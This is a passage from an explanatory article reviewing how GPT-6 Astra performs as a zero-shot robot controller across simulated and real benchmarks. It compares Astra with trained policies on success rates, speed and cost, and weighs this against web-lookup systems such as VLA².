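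### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on 3 September 2026. Within weeks, several teams had connected it to robots without training a robot policy. Williams describes videos of it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slicing cucumbers and solving a simulated Rubik's Cube. The painting was its fifth attempt. The videos show that the model can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

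The largest measured test is in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Astra attempted each of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot, 50 times. At every turn, it received three camera images, the positions of both grippers and a text record of what had happened so far, but no depth measurements. It output a target position in metres, angles in degrees and a gripper opening, and ordinary software planned the path and moved the arm. The next turn's input included how far the gripper had ended up from the target. Each episode was limited to 100 turns.

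They compared it with 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The success rates, in percent:

| Kind of task | Astra | Best trained policy for that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 4.4 (MolmoAct2) |
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5 | 17.0 (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 (DM0.5) |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 32.3 (G0.5) |
| Precision | 4.0 | 20.4 (G0.5) |
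| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 (DM0.5) |

The task most relevant to unfamiliar objects is "general pickup", in which the robot must find a named object among several and lift it ten centimetres. Astra succeeded in 42 of 50 episodes (84 percent), while the best of the four strongest trained policies scored 28 percent. GPT-5.5 averaged under 1 percent across the benchmark but scored 20 percent on this task, higher than three of those four policies. General models seem to be better at identifying the object an instruction refers to, and Astra is the first in these tests that could often pick it up.

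The comparison is not quite even, because the language models also received a description of each task and its scoring rules, and the trained policies did not. For general pickup, the description adds little beyond the instruction, so it probably doesn't explain the 56-point gap. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI's training data included material from the benchmark. By 1 October, Williams was writing that Astra had only briefly been the top-rated model overall.

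Astra often interpreted the task correctly but failed at the movement. In a mahjong task, for instance, it chose the right tile but never completed the task, while G0.5 succeeded 90 percent of the time. In a tower-building task, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues ran Astra on LIBERO-Plus, among other benchmarks, in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026). It succeeded in 334 of 400 episodes (83.5 percent), close to the 83.9 percent reported for π0.5 and well below the 94.6 percent reported for CogACT2. With ten episodes for each of LIBERO's 40 base tasks, the margin of error is about four points either way. Zhou and colleagues call this zero-shot, but in these runs Astra's prompt included a demonstration, with video frames, a written description and the recorded movements.

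On five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, success rose from 64 percent without a demonstration to 86 percent with all three parts, over 50 episodes each. The demonstrations showed the same task under a different disturbance. Most LIBERO-Plus disturbances don't move the target, so the recorded positions would often still have been nearly right.

On RoboDojo, by contrast, success fell when Astra was given a demonstration. Zhang and colleagues gave it one example from a different layout of the same task and compared results across 340 matched episodes. Success fell from 22.9 percent without the example to 17.9 percent when the example was given as images and gripper positions, and to 12.9 percent when it was given as a written description. The first drop could be chance, since 31 episodes improved and 48 got worse. The drop with the written description is unlikely to be chance, since 18 improved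 and 52 got worse. One explanation they suggest is that Astra carried over positions from the example that didn't fit the new scene. If so, a general model has the same weakness as systems that copy actions from retrieved demonstrations.

Astra can also correct itself during an episode. Zhang and colleagues took eight pickup scenes that it had already solved and disturbed its inputs or movements. It solved all eight with the camera images upside down, and three when every movement missed its target by a random distance averaging ten centimetres. In one episode with reversed coordinates, it wrote in its notes that it had confused forward and back, then changed direction. Eight scenes are too few to rank the disturbances. The trained policies weren't tested this way, so it's unclear how much better Astra is at correcting itself.

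Fine movement remained the main weakness in other tests. Zhou and colleagues built 36 scenes from familiar LIBERO objects that required careful turning, such as passing a long bar through a narrow gap. Astra solved 4 without demonstrations and 18 with them. On a humanoid robot with jointed fingers, it succeeded in 19 percent of episodes, compared with a reported 60.5 percent for the best trained policy.

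### Real robots, delay and cost

The real-robot results are much more limited. Zhou and colleagues ran five tasks five times each, and Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without an example and 20 of 25 with one. It placed a block in a bowl every time, but without an example it never grasped a mango that fitted the gripper only across its shorter side. It also knocked over the shelf in a shelf task.

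Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one succeeded completely. Because the tests were cut short, these attempts don't give a reliable success rate, but the damage is still a serious finding.

A report published on Huxiu, *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), shows the same contrast between coarse and fine movement. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

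Astra is also slow. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an average LIBERO-Plus episode took 7.8 minutes, about nine times as long as with the trained policies they timed. A RoboDojo episode took 28 minutes. In a walking test reported in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls to the model. The calls averaged 40 seconds each, or almost three hours in total, and the simulator was paused during each one. A real robot can wait this long when handling a stationary object such as a bowl, but not when working at a conveyor belt or keeping its balance.

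The only prices per episode come from companies. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports about $5 on a two-armed robot. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data for training AI. In Toloka's own test, Astra succeeded 90 percent of the time at a harder object-selection task, compared with 30 percent for a conventional control program. When Astra could only choose from a list of preset motions, it succeeded 25 percent of the time on a simpler task. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026), a hosting company's blog post, reports lower prices from tests by Robocurve, at $0.94 per run for Astra and $2.12 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Blanco calls the tester "OpenAI Robocurve", but Y Combinator lists it as a start-up that builds robot evaluations.

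The academic teams report token counts instead. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks, an episode used roughly 1.0 to 1.4 million tokens. Galbot's figures for RoboDojo are far higher, at about 22.6 million per episode when Astra controlled the robot directly and 12.5 million when it shared control with π0.5. Token use per episode therefore depends heavily on the task and on how much of the history the model receives again at each turn.

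### Is a separate lookup still worth having?

The remedies differ in what they require before a robot can handle a new object, and in what they add to each episode afterwards:

| Remedy | Preparation for one new object | Extra work in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed demonstrations | Altered recordings and more training | None |
| Labelled photographs, as in ObjectVLA | 20 photographs with boxes and more training | The policy first outputs a box |
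| Training the policy to use instructions | None, if the VLM knows the word | None |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulated copy of the object and many attempts | None |
| Astra as the controller | None, if it knows the object | Minutes of waiting and roughly $1 to $5 |
| Web lookup, as in VLA² | About 40 seconds the first time | About 36 seconds for planning, tracking and checking |

Web retrieval clearly helped VLA² with only one object, Moutai. A model much larger than VLA²'s nine-billion-parameter VLM would very likely have learned that Moutai is a liquor sold in bottles, and could choose "wine bottle" without a search. For well-known things, then, web retrieval may only have made up for the VLM's small size. Astra's result on general pickup adds to the case against a separate lookup, because Astra found and lifted named objects without a detector, a mask or a list of training nouns.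 For facts it lacks, a developer can give the model that controls the robot web search as one more tool.

The main arguments for keeping the lookup separate are speed and better movement. A lookup happens once per object, and a fast policy can then do the task as often as needed. Astra has to work through every episode again, and it still does worse than trained policies at precise tasks and long ones. It is also too large to run on a robot, as the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen pointed out to Williams, so a robot would need a smaller model on board in case the connection fails. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model may eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Speed and price could improve quickly, which would weaken the speed argument. The problems with contact and fine alignment might take longer to solve.

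Even a general model can't know which cup belongs to the user or what a product released after its training ended looks like. Training the missing knowledge in can't cover everything either, because someone must first notice that an object is missing.

Combining a general model with a trained policy may suit many robots better than using either alone. In the Galbot experiments, Astra corrected the target and prepared the contact, then π0.5 took over the movement. Together they succeeded in 48 percent of episodes on a subset of RoboDojo tasks, using a little over half as many tokens as direct control. VLA² divides the work similarly.

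Nobody seems to have tested Astra on the Hard level or used it as the VLM in VLA². Running VLA² with Astra as its VLM, with and without web access, would show whether retrieval still helps with objects like Moutai. The test should also include a few products released after Astra's training ended. If web access helps only with these newer products, a robot could search only for names its model doesn't recognise.
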